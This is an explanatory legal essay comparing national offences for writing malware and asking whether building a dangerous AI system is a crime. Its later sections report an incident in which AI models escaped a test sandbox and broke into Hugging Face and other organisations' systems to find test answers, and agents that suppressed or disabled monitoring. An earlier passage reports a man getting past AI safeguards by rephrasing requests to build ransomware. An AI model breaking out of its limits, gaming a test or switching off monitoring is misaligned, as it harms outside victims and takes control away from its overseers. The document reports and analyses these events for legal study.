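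Storm, Hutchins and Huddleston all wrote software, but prosecutors relied heavily on what they did afterwards. Storm kept running and updating a service, Hutchins updated Kronos for sale, and Huddleston sold NanoCore and licensed other people's malware. Prosecutors have much less conduct to rely on when an author finishes a program and does nothing more with it, however dangerous the program is.

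## Which countries punish writing malicious code that is never released?

Britain, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Russia make it an offence to write malicious code, even if the author never releases it. Most of them require that the author had a criminal plan, or at least accepted that the program would be used for crime. Russia comes closest to punishing the writing alone. Chinese criminal law also covers making viruses, but only if serious consequences follow.

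### Britain: intent to make, belief to supply

Britain's offence is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under the current text, which the government publishes as *Computer misuse offences*, a person is guilty if they make, adapt or supply "any article", including a program, intending someone to use it to commit or help commit one of the Act's main offences. Those offences are unauthorised access, impairing a computer, and causing or risking serious damage.

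A second rule applies only to people who supply an article or offer to supply it. They commit an offence if they believe someone is likely to use the article for a crime, even if they don't intend one themselves. Parliament included this difference when it created the section in 2006, as the original wording in *Part 5 Miscellaneous* confirms.

Suppose the programmer writes a tool that finds weak passwords. She wants network administrators to use it, but thinks thieves will probably use it too. While the tool is on her own computer, she has committed no offence, because she doesn't intend the thefts. Once she offers it for download, she may well have committed one, even though she still doesn't intend them.

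Of these countries, Britain has the clearest statutory split between creator and distributor. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention and German law treat the two alike. The British split makes sense. While the programmer keeps the tool to herself, the danger depends on what she plans to do with it, so her intent is a reasonable test. Once she hands it over, the danger depends on other people's plans, so the test becomes what she believed about those people.

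The supply rule in section 3A is also easier to satisfy than England's general offence of assisting crime, because it requires only a belief that a crime is *likely*, rather than a belief that one *will* follow.

Section 3A applies regardless of what the tool was designed for. A maker's guilt depends on intent alone, an approach that the treaty's drafters rejected. Makers with no criminal intent face little risk, because it would be hard to prove that they had any. Suppliers of dual-use tools face more, because they can be guilty if they believe that criminal use is likely. Criminals are certain to use any popular network scanner, so its publisher could hardly deny believing this.

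The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and what thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals looks very different from posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the developer made the article solely to commit an offence, whether legitimate channels sell it, and whether many people use it lawfully. Suspicion does not count as belief, as with the assisting offences. In effect, the guidance brings back much of the design test that Parliament left out. But the Act doesn't define "likely", and a court could read the word more broadly than prosecutors do.

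Possession alone is not an offence in Britain, though obtaining a tool can be. Until 2015 the section covered people who wrote a tool for their own attacks and people who obtained one in order to supply it, but not people who downloaded one for their own attacks. Parliament closed this gap with an amendment, which Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* sets out.

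A section 3A offence can be tried by a jury, so the English law of attempt applies to it. Police who find an unfinished program and a written plan of attack could therefore have grounds for a charge of attempt.

Making or supplying the tool carries a maximum of two years in prison, much less than using it. The maximum is ten years for impairing a computer, fourteen for causing or risking serious damage, and life if that damage is to human welfare or national security.

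The cases in the guidance involve people who did far more than write code. In *R v Mudd*, a teenager wrote a program that flooded websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others, who carried out 1.7 million attacks. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years to 21 months. In *R v Martin*, a young man admitted a section 3A offence along with attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and was sentenced to two years. Neither case shows how a court would treat someone who wrote a malicious program but never released it.

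Researchers have long asked for a statutory defence. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) complained that the newly revised guidance for prosecutors left them uncertain of their legal position. The guidance lists public-interest factors, such as the damage caused and whether the suspect wanted money, but a researcher can't know in advance how a prosecutor will weigh them. In 2023 Patrick Vallance recommended a public-interest defence in a review for the government, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said ministers were looking at creating one. The main worry is that any hacker caught inside a network would claim to be doing research. A workable defence therefore needs conditions that a court can check, such as prompt reporting to the network's owner.

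The proposals mostly concern unauthorised access. If a defence limited to access made a researcher's entry into a system lawful, a program she wrote for that purpose would not be a tool for crime. But if she published the program believing that criminals were likely to use it, the supply rule would still apply, and she would need a defence to section 3A itself.

### Germany: a criminal purpose that shows

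Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling, distributing or otherwise providing computer programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Other sections extend it to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The *Synopse* (2024), an official comparison of existing and proposed wording, shows the extension to data alteration. These extensions would cover a self-spreading program. The maximum sentence, originally one year, is now two years, according to Lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*. That is the lowest maximum the EU directive allows.

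Germans soon called the section the "hacker paragraph", and security professionals feared, with some reason, that it had outlawed their tools. In its original explanation of the bill, the government said that the law would cover a tool even if crime was only one of its purposes. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, warned that the wording was very broad. The government replied that it didn't cover dual-use tools, but parliament didn't change the text.

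Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that tested clients' networks by simulating attacks, sometimes with malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools, some of which he had written, and knew that a few students misused them. The third used a common scanning tool called nmap on Linux and was afraid that merely installing the tool might be a crime.

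In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a panel of the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to admit the complaints because none of the three complainants risked punishment under the section as properly understood. That reading still gave them most of what they wanted.

The judges read the offence as covering a program only if its developer wrote or modified it with the intention of using it for one of the listed crimes. That intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program itself or in advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. It is not enough that a program is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime, so dual-use tools fall outside the offence. The judges considered a broader reading unconstitutional because German courts may not extend a criminal law beyond its wording.

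Under this test, the creator's state of mind matters even when somebody else is on trial. If a programmer writes a virus out of curiosity and a thief later sells an exact copy, the thief can argue that the program never had a criminal purpose. A court might answer that the purpose is obvious if the program spreads without permission and wipes disks. The decision leaves that question to the ordinary criminal courts. The German judges were trying to combine the treaty's objective test with the ordinary meaning of "purpose", which applies to people rather than programs. The computer scientists and hackers who advised the court had similarly argued that a program has no single identifiable purpose.

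The required mental element is lower than the treaty's. The judges relied on the prevailing view among German scholars that conditional intent (*Eventualvorsatz*) is enough. A person has it if they expect that someone may use the program for a crime and accept that outcome, even if they would rather it didn't happen. This is close to recklessness, but a person who sees the risk and seriously trusts that no one will use the program for a crime is only negligent. Prosecutors need concrete evidence that the person accepted the outcome.

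The testing company planned to use malware only with its clients' consent, so it could obtain real malware, even from a dubious forum. The judges suggested that it could reduce any remaining risk by keeping good records of that consent. The same reasoning would not cover passing the malware to people it had no reason to trust. Someone who posts such a program freely on the internet cannot know who will get it, and the judges thought a court might readily infer that the person accepted its criminal use. A court could not infer this in the same way about an author who keeps her program offline. In practice, Germany therefore also treats distributors more harshly than makers, although it uses the same mental element for both.

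Germany also lets the author escape punishment after committing the offence. Under a rule that section 202c borrows from the law on counterfeiting equipment, the author must voluntarily give up the plan, remove any danger they have created that others will carry it out, and destroy the tool or surrender it to the authorities. This suits an offence committed before anyone has suffered harm, because it gives the author a strong reason to stop.

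The argument continued after the 2009 decision. The justice ministry's draft law of November 2024, BMJ (2024), aimed to separate acceptable security research from criminal hacking and to raise sentences for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. Kipker, in *The new cybercriminal law*, noted that it would amend the offences of spying on, intercepting and altering data but leave section 202c alone. The change would still have helped some toolmakers, because preparing for lawful research is not preparing for a crime. But the draft never got beyond the ministry. According to the German article *Raus aus der Grauzone*, the present coalition's promise of legal certainty for researchers was still only a declaration of intent as of August 2026. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency has also called for protecting researchers from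 prosecution.

The German Informatics Society, which advised the court in 2009, wants a more radical change. In its white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) propose amending or even abolishing section 202c, so that the law punishes using a hacking tool for a crime instead of making or providing one. They argue that criminals ignore the ban, so it mainly deters well-meaning researchers.

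The 2009 decision protected a professor who taught the use of these tools, which is hard to reconcile with their further claim that researchers can't learn to use them without breaking the law. The worry about deterrence is more convincing, because a researcher who would eventually win in court may still face a police search, legal fees and the loss of her computers for months. But abolishing the offence would deprive prosecutors of their simplest charge against someone who writes ransomware to order and is arrested before the customer uses it. It would also put Germany in breach of the EU directive.

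### Japan: a program meant for other people's computers

Japan added its malware offences to the Penal Code in 2011. Article 168-2 punishes anyone who, without legitimate grounds, creates or provides a program containing "unauthorized commands" to be run on other people's computers. Such commands stop a computer from doing what its user intends, or make it do something the user does not intend. The Article also covers the program's written code, so the author doesn't need to have produced a working version. The maximum sentence is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Article 168-3 covers acquiring or storing such a program for the same purpose, with a maximum of two years in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen, according to an English translation of a Supreme Court of Japan judgment.

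A programmer who is merely curious, or who gives her code to a colleague to test on isolated machines, is not guilty because she lacks the required purpose. If she means to infect strangers' computers, she is guilty as soon as she has created the program. She is not guilty while it is unfinished, because Japan punishes attempts to run malware on other people's computers but not attempts to create it. English law can apply before the program is finished.

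In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, who had built malware with generative AI. He combined answers from AI systems available online into a program that would encrypt a victim's data and demand cryptocurrency. Police arrested him on 27 May 2024 on suspicion of creating a program with unauthorised commands, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). He had no background in programming, and the police did not think he had used the program, according to La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024).

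Hayashi said the code took him less than six hours. He got around the AI systems' safeguards by rephrasing his requests, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*. His purpose was easy to prove because he told the police he wanted to make money through ransomware.

The Tokyo District Court sentenced Hayashi in October 2024 to three years in prison, suspended for four years. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays reports that prosecutors had asked for four years and that he was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI. It is hard to tell from the sentence how seriously the court took the malware, because Hayashi had also impersonated other people to buy SIM cards. The maximum for creating malware is three years, so the prosecutors' request for four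 suggests that they were counting other offences too.

Hayashi's conviction is still a rare example of someone being convicted for making malware that apparently harmed nobody. US federal prosecutors would have struggled to charge him on the same facts, because he had no known customer or victim. Using AI made no difference to the offence under Japanese law, but it let an unskilled person get far enough to commit it.

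In January 2022, the Supreme Court of Japan limited which programs count as malware. A web designer had put a script from Coinhive, a service for making money from websites, on his music site. The script used part of the processing power of visitors' computers to earn cryptocurrency for him, without asking them. Prosecutors charged him under Article 168-3 with storing the script. A court in Yokohama acquitted him, but the Tokyo High Court convicted him and fined him 100,000 yen. The Supreme Court quashed the conviction and dismissed the prosecutors' appeal, which restored the acquittal.

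The judges accepted that the script made visitors' computers do something the visitors had not agreed to. But the law also required the commands to be "unauthorized", which the judges treated as a question of what society can accept. The script affected visitors' computers only slightly, and it ran in much the same way as advertising programs, which most web users tolerate. Ransomware would clearly fail this test. For programs between those extremes, an author has to predict what judges will consider socially acceptable. The test is fairer to harmless experiments than a literal reading would be, but it is not very precise.

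### Switzerland, Russia and China

In Switzerland, Article 144bis of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who makes, imports, advertises or supplies a program for altering, deleting or disabling data if they know or must assume that someone will use it for that purpose. A programmer who writes a virus for a customer is therefore guilty when she finishes it. The article also punishes giving instructions for making such a program. Article 143bis covers programs for breaking into computers, but it applies only to people who market them or make them available, so writing one without passing it on is not an offence under that article.

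Swiss courts read "must assume" in the law on handling stolen goods as a form of conditional intent, although the phrase sounds like negligence. If they read it the same way in the malicious code offence, a programmer who keeps her virus offline and expects nobody to use it is not guilty.

Russia's Article 273 requires the least proof of the author's plans. It punishes anyone who creates, distributes or uses a program knowing that it is intended to destroy, block, alter or copy information without authorisation, or to disable the information's protection. A prosecutor must show that the author knew what the program was for, but not that she wanted anyone to use it. The basic offence carries up to four years in prison, or up to seven if it has grave consequences.

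Read literally, this makes the curious programmer a criminal as soon as she finishes her self-spreading program. But in guidance issued to judges in December 2022, Russia's Supreme Court said that creating such a program for education or security testing is not an offence. Nor is running one for those purposes on one's own devices, or on someone else's with the owner's consent, if it causes no unauthorised damage. A programmer who wrote hers to learn how such programs work has a good argument, but she may have to persuade a court that this was her reason.

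China, by contrast, punishes making or spreading computer viruses and other destructive programs only if doing so affects the normal operation of computer systems and has serious consequences, under Article 286 of its Criminal Law. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecution office lists what counts as serious, including supplying such a program at least ten times, earning 5,000 yuan from it or causing losses of 10,000 yuan. These thresholds are low, but an author who keeps the program on her own disk can't meet any of them. A related offence in Article 285 applies only to people who provide others with tools for entering or controlling computers.

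The Chinese rule spares harmless authors without requiring courts to guess what they intended. But police who find a finished virus before its release cannot charge the author under Article 286, even if she has written down whom she plans to attack. This is a serious weakness when the program could spread around the world in hours.

### Portugal's exemption for researchers

Portugal exempts certain conduct by researchers from punishment under Article 8-A of its cybercrime law, which was added by Decree-Law 125/2025 of 4 December 2025. Petersen and colleagues summarise the article as requiring researchers to act in good faith and without a financial motive, cause no damage, and promptly report the flaws they find. Researchers must meet all of these conditions, so one who finds a serious flaw and demands payment for her silence gets no protection.

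The exemption in Article 8-A covers illegal access and interception, the offences that people looking for flaws are most likely to commit. It does not cover damaging data or the separate Portuguese offence of illegitimately producing programs intended to damage data, so it would not help someone who writes a self-spreading program. They would have to argue that writing it for research was not illegitimate.

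Poland protects toolmakers more directly, because the article that criminalises making hacking tools also exempts people who act solely to secure computer systems. Petersen and colleagues consider this the most liberal approach in Europe. A researcher who writes an attack program to test a defence can rely on the exemption without first showing that she followed reporting rules.

### The programmer's five acts, country by country

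The answers below concern the programmer's self-spreading program, which can alter data on other people's computers. In the second column, her colleague tests the program on isolated machines with the owner's consent. Where an answer depends on the programmer's plans, she is not guilty if she wrote the program out of curiosity and had no criminal plan.

| Country | Keeps it offline | Gives it to a colleague for testing | Publishes it | Sells it to a criminal | Releases it |
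|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only if she intends criminal use | No | If she believes criminal use is likely | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Only if she wrote it for crime and this shows | No | If its criminal purpose shows and she accepts criminal use | Yes, if its criminal purpose shows | Yes |
| Japan | Only if she means it to run on unsuspecting people's computers | No | Only if she means it to run on unsuspecting people's computers | Yes, if she means the buyer to use it on victims | Yes |
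| Switzerland | Only if she knows or must assume that someone will use it to damage data | No | If she knows or must assume that someone will use it to damage data | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes, unless she wrote it for study or authorised testing | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | No | Only if serious consequences follow | Only if serious consequences follow | Only if serious consequences follow |
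| Portugal | Possibly, if a court considers writing it illegitimate | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| United States (federal law) | No | No | Only if she means to help a crime that someone then commits or attempts | If she means to help and the buyer attempts an attack, or if they conspired | Yes, if she intends damage |

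## Is building a dangerous AI system already a crime anywhere?

Building a dangerous AI system is generally not a crime. The main computer crime and AI laws do not make it an offence to build a general AI system just because it could do great harm. The closest offences cover narrow tools. Malware laws can cover a model built mainly to break into computers, and Britain has enacted an offence of making tools that generate child sexual abuse images. The European Union, California and New York have rules for developers of the most capable general models, but enforce them with fines and civil penalties rather than prison.

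### When is an AI model a hacking tool?

Suppose the programmer trains an AI model instead of writing a self-spreading program. She starts with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and trains it on records of successful network intrusions until it can break into company networks by itself.

A court would first have to decide whether the law covers AI models. This is easy in Britain, where the tool can be any program or data in electronic form, so the weights alone would qualify. The Budapest Convention and German law refer to computer programs. Weights look more like data, but they are useless without software to run them, so a court could treat the two as one tool. Japan's offence is the hardest to apply to a model, because it covers programs containing unauthorised commands, and a model contains no particular commands until someone asks it for them. Ryuki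 Hayashi's crime was creating ransomware with the help of AI systems, which were not themselves the malware.

The treaty's next test is whether she designed or adapted the model primarily for crime. It is even harder to tell a model's purpose from its weights than a program's purpose from its code, so a court would need evidence of how she made the model and what she planned to do with it. The court would consider what she trained it to do, what else it can do, and whether she removed safeguards that made the original model refuse criminal requests. As with ordinary malware, her messages, advertisements and customers would probably matter most.

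Training a model for break-ins doesn't prove a criminal purpose, because security companies want such models to test their clients' defences. They may even train a model to avoid detection, because real attackers do. If the programmer had also trained hers to write ransom notes, it would be much harder to believe that she built it for defence. She would still have to intend criminal use. If she did, she could be guilty in Britain or Germany as soon as the model was finished, without attacking anyone.

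Crime is not the primary purpose of a general model that can also hack, even if it is better at breaking into computers than any dedicated tool. Its developer trains it to write software, answer questions and do office work, and its hacking ability comes largely from its skill with code. The German constitutional judges held that even a program's special suitability for crime is not enough. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that intent is also hard to prove because a general model has so many lawful uses.

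If a criminal retrains a general model to break into computers, the criminal has adapted it, and the treaty's test applies to the new version. The original developer is not guilty of making a hacking tool unless it intended that result.

Releasing a general model carries more legal risk in Britain, because section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used for computer crime, whatever it was designed for. A company with millions of users could hardly deny believing that some of them would try to use its model that way. It could reply that its safeguards make success unlikely, or that it can cut off anyone it catches. Neither reply works well for an open-weight model, because users can train the safeguards away and run the model on their own machines. The guidance for prosecutors gives weight to widespread lawful use, so a prosecution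 seems unlikely, but the wording of the Act would allow one. The supply rule does not apply to a company that keeps its model to itself.

### Britain's offence of making an image generator

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the closest existing precedent for an offence that applies while an AI system is still being developed. The section makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover model weights and a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with two for making a hacking tool.

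The maker commits the offence by making the generator, even if nobody uses it to produce an image and it never leaves the maker's computer.

The section does not say what a maker must intend or know. The phrase "for use for creating" suggests that the maker must intend that use, which would exclude a company whose general image model a determined customer could misuse. But a court may have to decide whether it is enough to know that people will use the thing in this way.

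People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A careless person could still be convicted, for example if they downloaded a collection of models and ignored an obvious warning in a file name. A separate defence covers people who were sent a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

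This offence is narrower for suppliers than section 3A in one respect, because it covers only things made or adapted for creating abuse images. A company that supplies an ordinary image model is therefore not guilty merely because it expects some misuse.

The Act protects people who make or hold a generator in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It also protects the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, in their official work. It has no general exemption for research, so an AI company building a generator to study the problem would have to prove that its purpose was to prevent crime. The government also planned a power to let approved organisations hold generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. This arrangement is closer to a licence than to the treaty's exemption for authorised testing, because the state chooses who may do the work.

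If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived in it is guilty too. Connivance roughly means knowing about the wrongdoing and letting it continue. An executive who simply failed to supervise the engineers would not be covered.

The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's collection of documents on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The official text of late July 2026 still marked section 72 as not in force. The offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

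Section 99 creates a similar offence for tools that generate fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* says it covers making, adapting and supplying these tools, but does not list possession. Both offences can apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

In March 2026 the House of Lords backed an amendment on unsafe chatbots to the same bill. A crime of building an unsafe chatbot would have gone well beyond image generators, because a chatbot is a general product. The amendment does not seem to have survived as a separate offence. Osborne Clarke's overview of the final Act lists the two kinds of generator among the new AI offences and mentions no crime of building a chatbot. The government preferred to deal with chatbots through the Online Safety Act, under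 which Ofcom regulates companies that provide online services.

Parliament could draft section 72 so strictly because a tool made for producing child abuse images, like a counterfeiter's plate, has almost no legitimate use, and a court can fairly easily tell what the tool is for. Neither is true of a general model that might be dangerous because it is very capable.

### Where the AI laws attach their duties

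The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. The bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but not to building it. None of them prohibits a system simply for being too capable.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it may not cover some internal deployment, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. Providers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, but a developer normally counts as a provider only if it has put a model on the EU market or is about to. A company that builds a model purely for its own research may therefore never have these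 duties.

The exemption applies only to the AI Act, so a developer who trains a model in Germany for criminals can't use the exemption as a defence to the German malware offence.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on amendments to the AI Act that delay many of the rules for high-risk systems and add systems for generating child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images to the banned practices. The agreement did not extend the Act to ban AI development.

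California's duties start earlier. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, as the first US state law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The law applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state.

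A company therefore has duties under SB 53 while it is still training its model, but it may continue as long as it makes the plan and the reports. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same pattern. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed amendments in March 2026 that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

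| Law | What triggers it | Does it forbid building a system? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| British image-generator offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator | Yes | Five years in prison |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Marketing, putting into service or use | No | A fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model | No | A civil penalty of $1 million per violation |
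| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developing a very large model | No | A civil penalty of $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 showed how these laws apply when a system does damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it used only for internal research. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full ability.

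The OpenAI models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

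Other companies had similar incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

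### Who had the required intent?

If a person at OpenAI had done what the models did, the case would be simple. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026) quotes the remark in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, along with several lawyers who disagree about what follows from it.

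A conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorisation, or intentional damage. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says this is difficult to apply to AI because the law assumes that a human intended the break-in. When an AI system breaks in without a human intending it, it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor could rely on.

The intention could be the models' own. They were trying to get into Hugging Face, at least in the sense that they selected it and kept working towards access. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* rejects this answer because it would treat the model as a person. That objection is sound under current law, because a court can't try or imprison a model, and a model's "intention" does not automatically belong to the company that runs it. An employer can be responsible for what its employees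 do at work, but an AI agent is not an employee.

Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that under US civil law, OpenAI would have to pay for an employee's break-in even if it had hired, trained and instructed the employee carefully. But when an AI agent breaks in, whoever sues has to show that people at OpenAI were negligent. Weil thinks the company would probably be liable if the law treated the models like employees, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, a high score on the test.

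The engineers could also face criminal liability, since they deliberately switched off safeguards and told the models to attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that this was a human decision and that the models had followed instructions. That is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but the instructions were for a test that OpenAI was entitled to run on its own systems, and an engineer can intend to remove a safeguard without intending the break-in that follows.

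Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. California says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If that is true, nobody at OpenAI knew those facts during the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

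### Could recklessness be enough?

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are less dismissive. They point to the provision on reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B). A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running a very capable model, with its safeguards off and a restricted connection to the outside, on a task that consisted of exploiting software weaknesses.

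This may well describe recklessness, but the provision also requires *intentional* access, so it doesn't cover the programmer whose self-spreading program escapes from a test machine.

Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers. Morris didn't control each copy and hadn't meant to do so much damage, but he released the program so that it would enter other people's computers. The court held that he had to intend the access, though not the damage. On the known facts, OpenAI's staff didn't intend any access to Hugging Face. The lawyers' other case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, differs from OpenAI's situation in the same way, because the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars and only the damage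 was unintended.

Under British law, a person can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer, but only if they know that the act causing the impairment is unauthorised.

Prosecutors would have a better argument if such incidents had happened before. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer one could say it didn't know it was possible. After several incidents, Kajunju thinks, another one is at least "knowing".

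Whether engineers know that they will lose control of an agent depends largely on how often it happens. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that was 80 times in 100 similar tests, engineers starting the next test could be practically certain of losing control again, which is what the Model Penal Code means by knowledge. If it was 80 times in a million tests, they would know only that there was a risk. Even a high rate would not prove they knew an agent would enter somebody else's computer, since a loss of control can stay inside the company.

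A prosecution would be much easier if an engineer had noticed that the models were inside another company's systems and let the test continue to see how far they got. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer intended the access from then on. The case would be easier still if someone had told the models to get the answers from wherever they could find them, knowing that this meant breaking in. Using an AI agent is no defence for a person who wants the crime committed.

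This weakens companies' incentive to monitor their AI systems. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Poor monitoring hurts the company in a civil case, but it can help the staff in a criminal one, because they are less likely to know what the models are doing. US courts do treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out, but ordinary inattention is not enough.

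President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, told the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but it can't remove the requirement of intent that Congress wrote into the offence. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would change the offence itself by making developers criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know of an AI agent's hacking abilities and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

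### Investigations and lawsuits

The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face incident in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had been charged by 13 October 2026.

State officials have relied on civil law instead. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had breached consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The plaintiff in a separate lawsuit argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Constantin, 2026,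 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says that case has no merit.

California went furthest. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November it sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm or danger that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

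The state does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Either could support the state's argument that the testing was unsafe. In a criminal trial, the difference would matter a great deal, because only someone who noticed a sign could consciously disregard the risk.

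California's complaint covers more than one test. It alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

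California brings neither of its two claims directly under SB 53, although that law was written for companies like OpenAI. The law's reporting duty may not cover the Hugging Face incident. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so lawyers could dispute whether this category applies.

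OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Similar incidents at its competitors don't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate, and they may help the state argue that the danger was foreseeable. But the cited disclosures from competitors all came after the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in early July.

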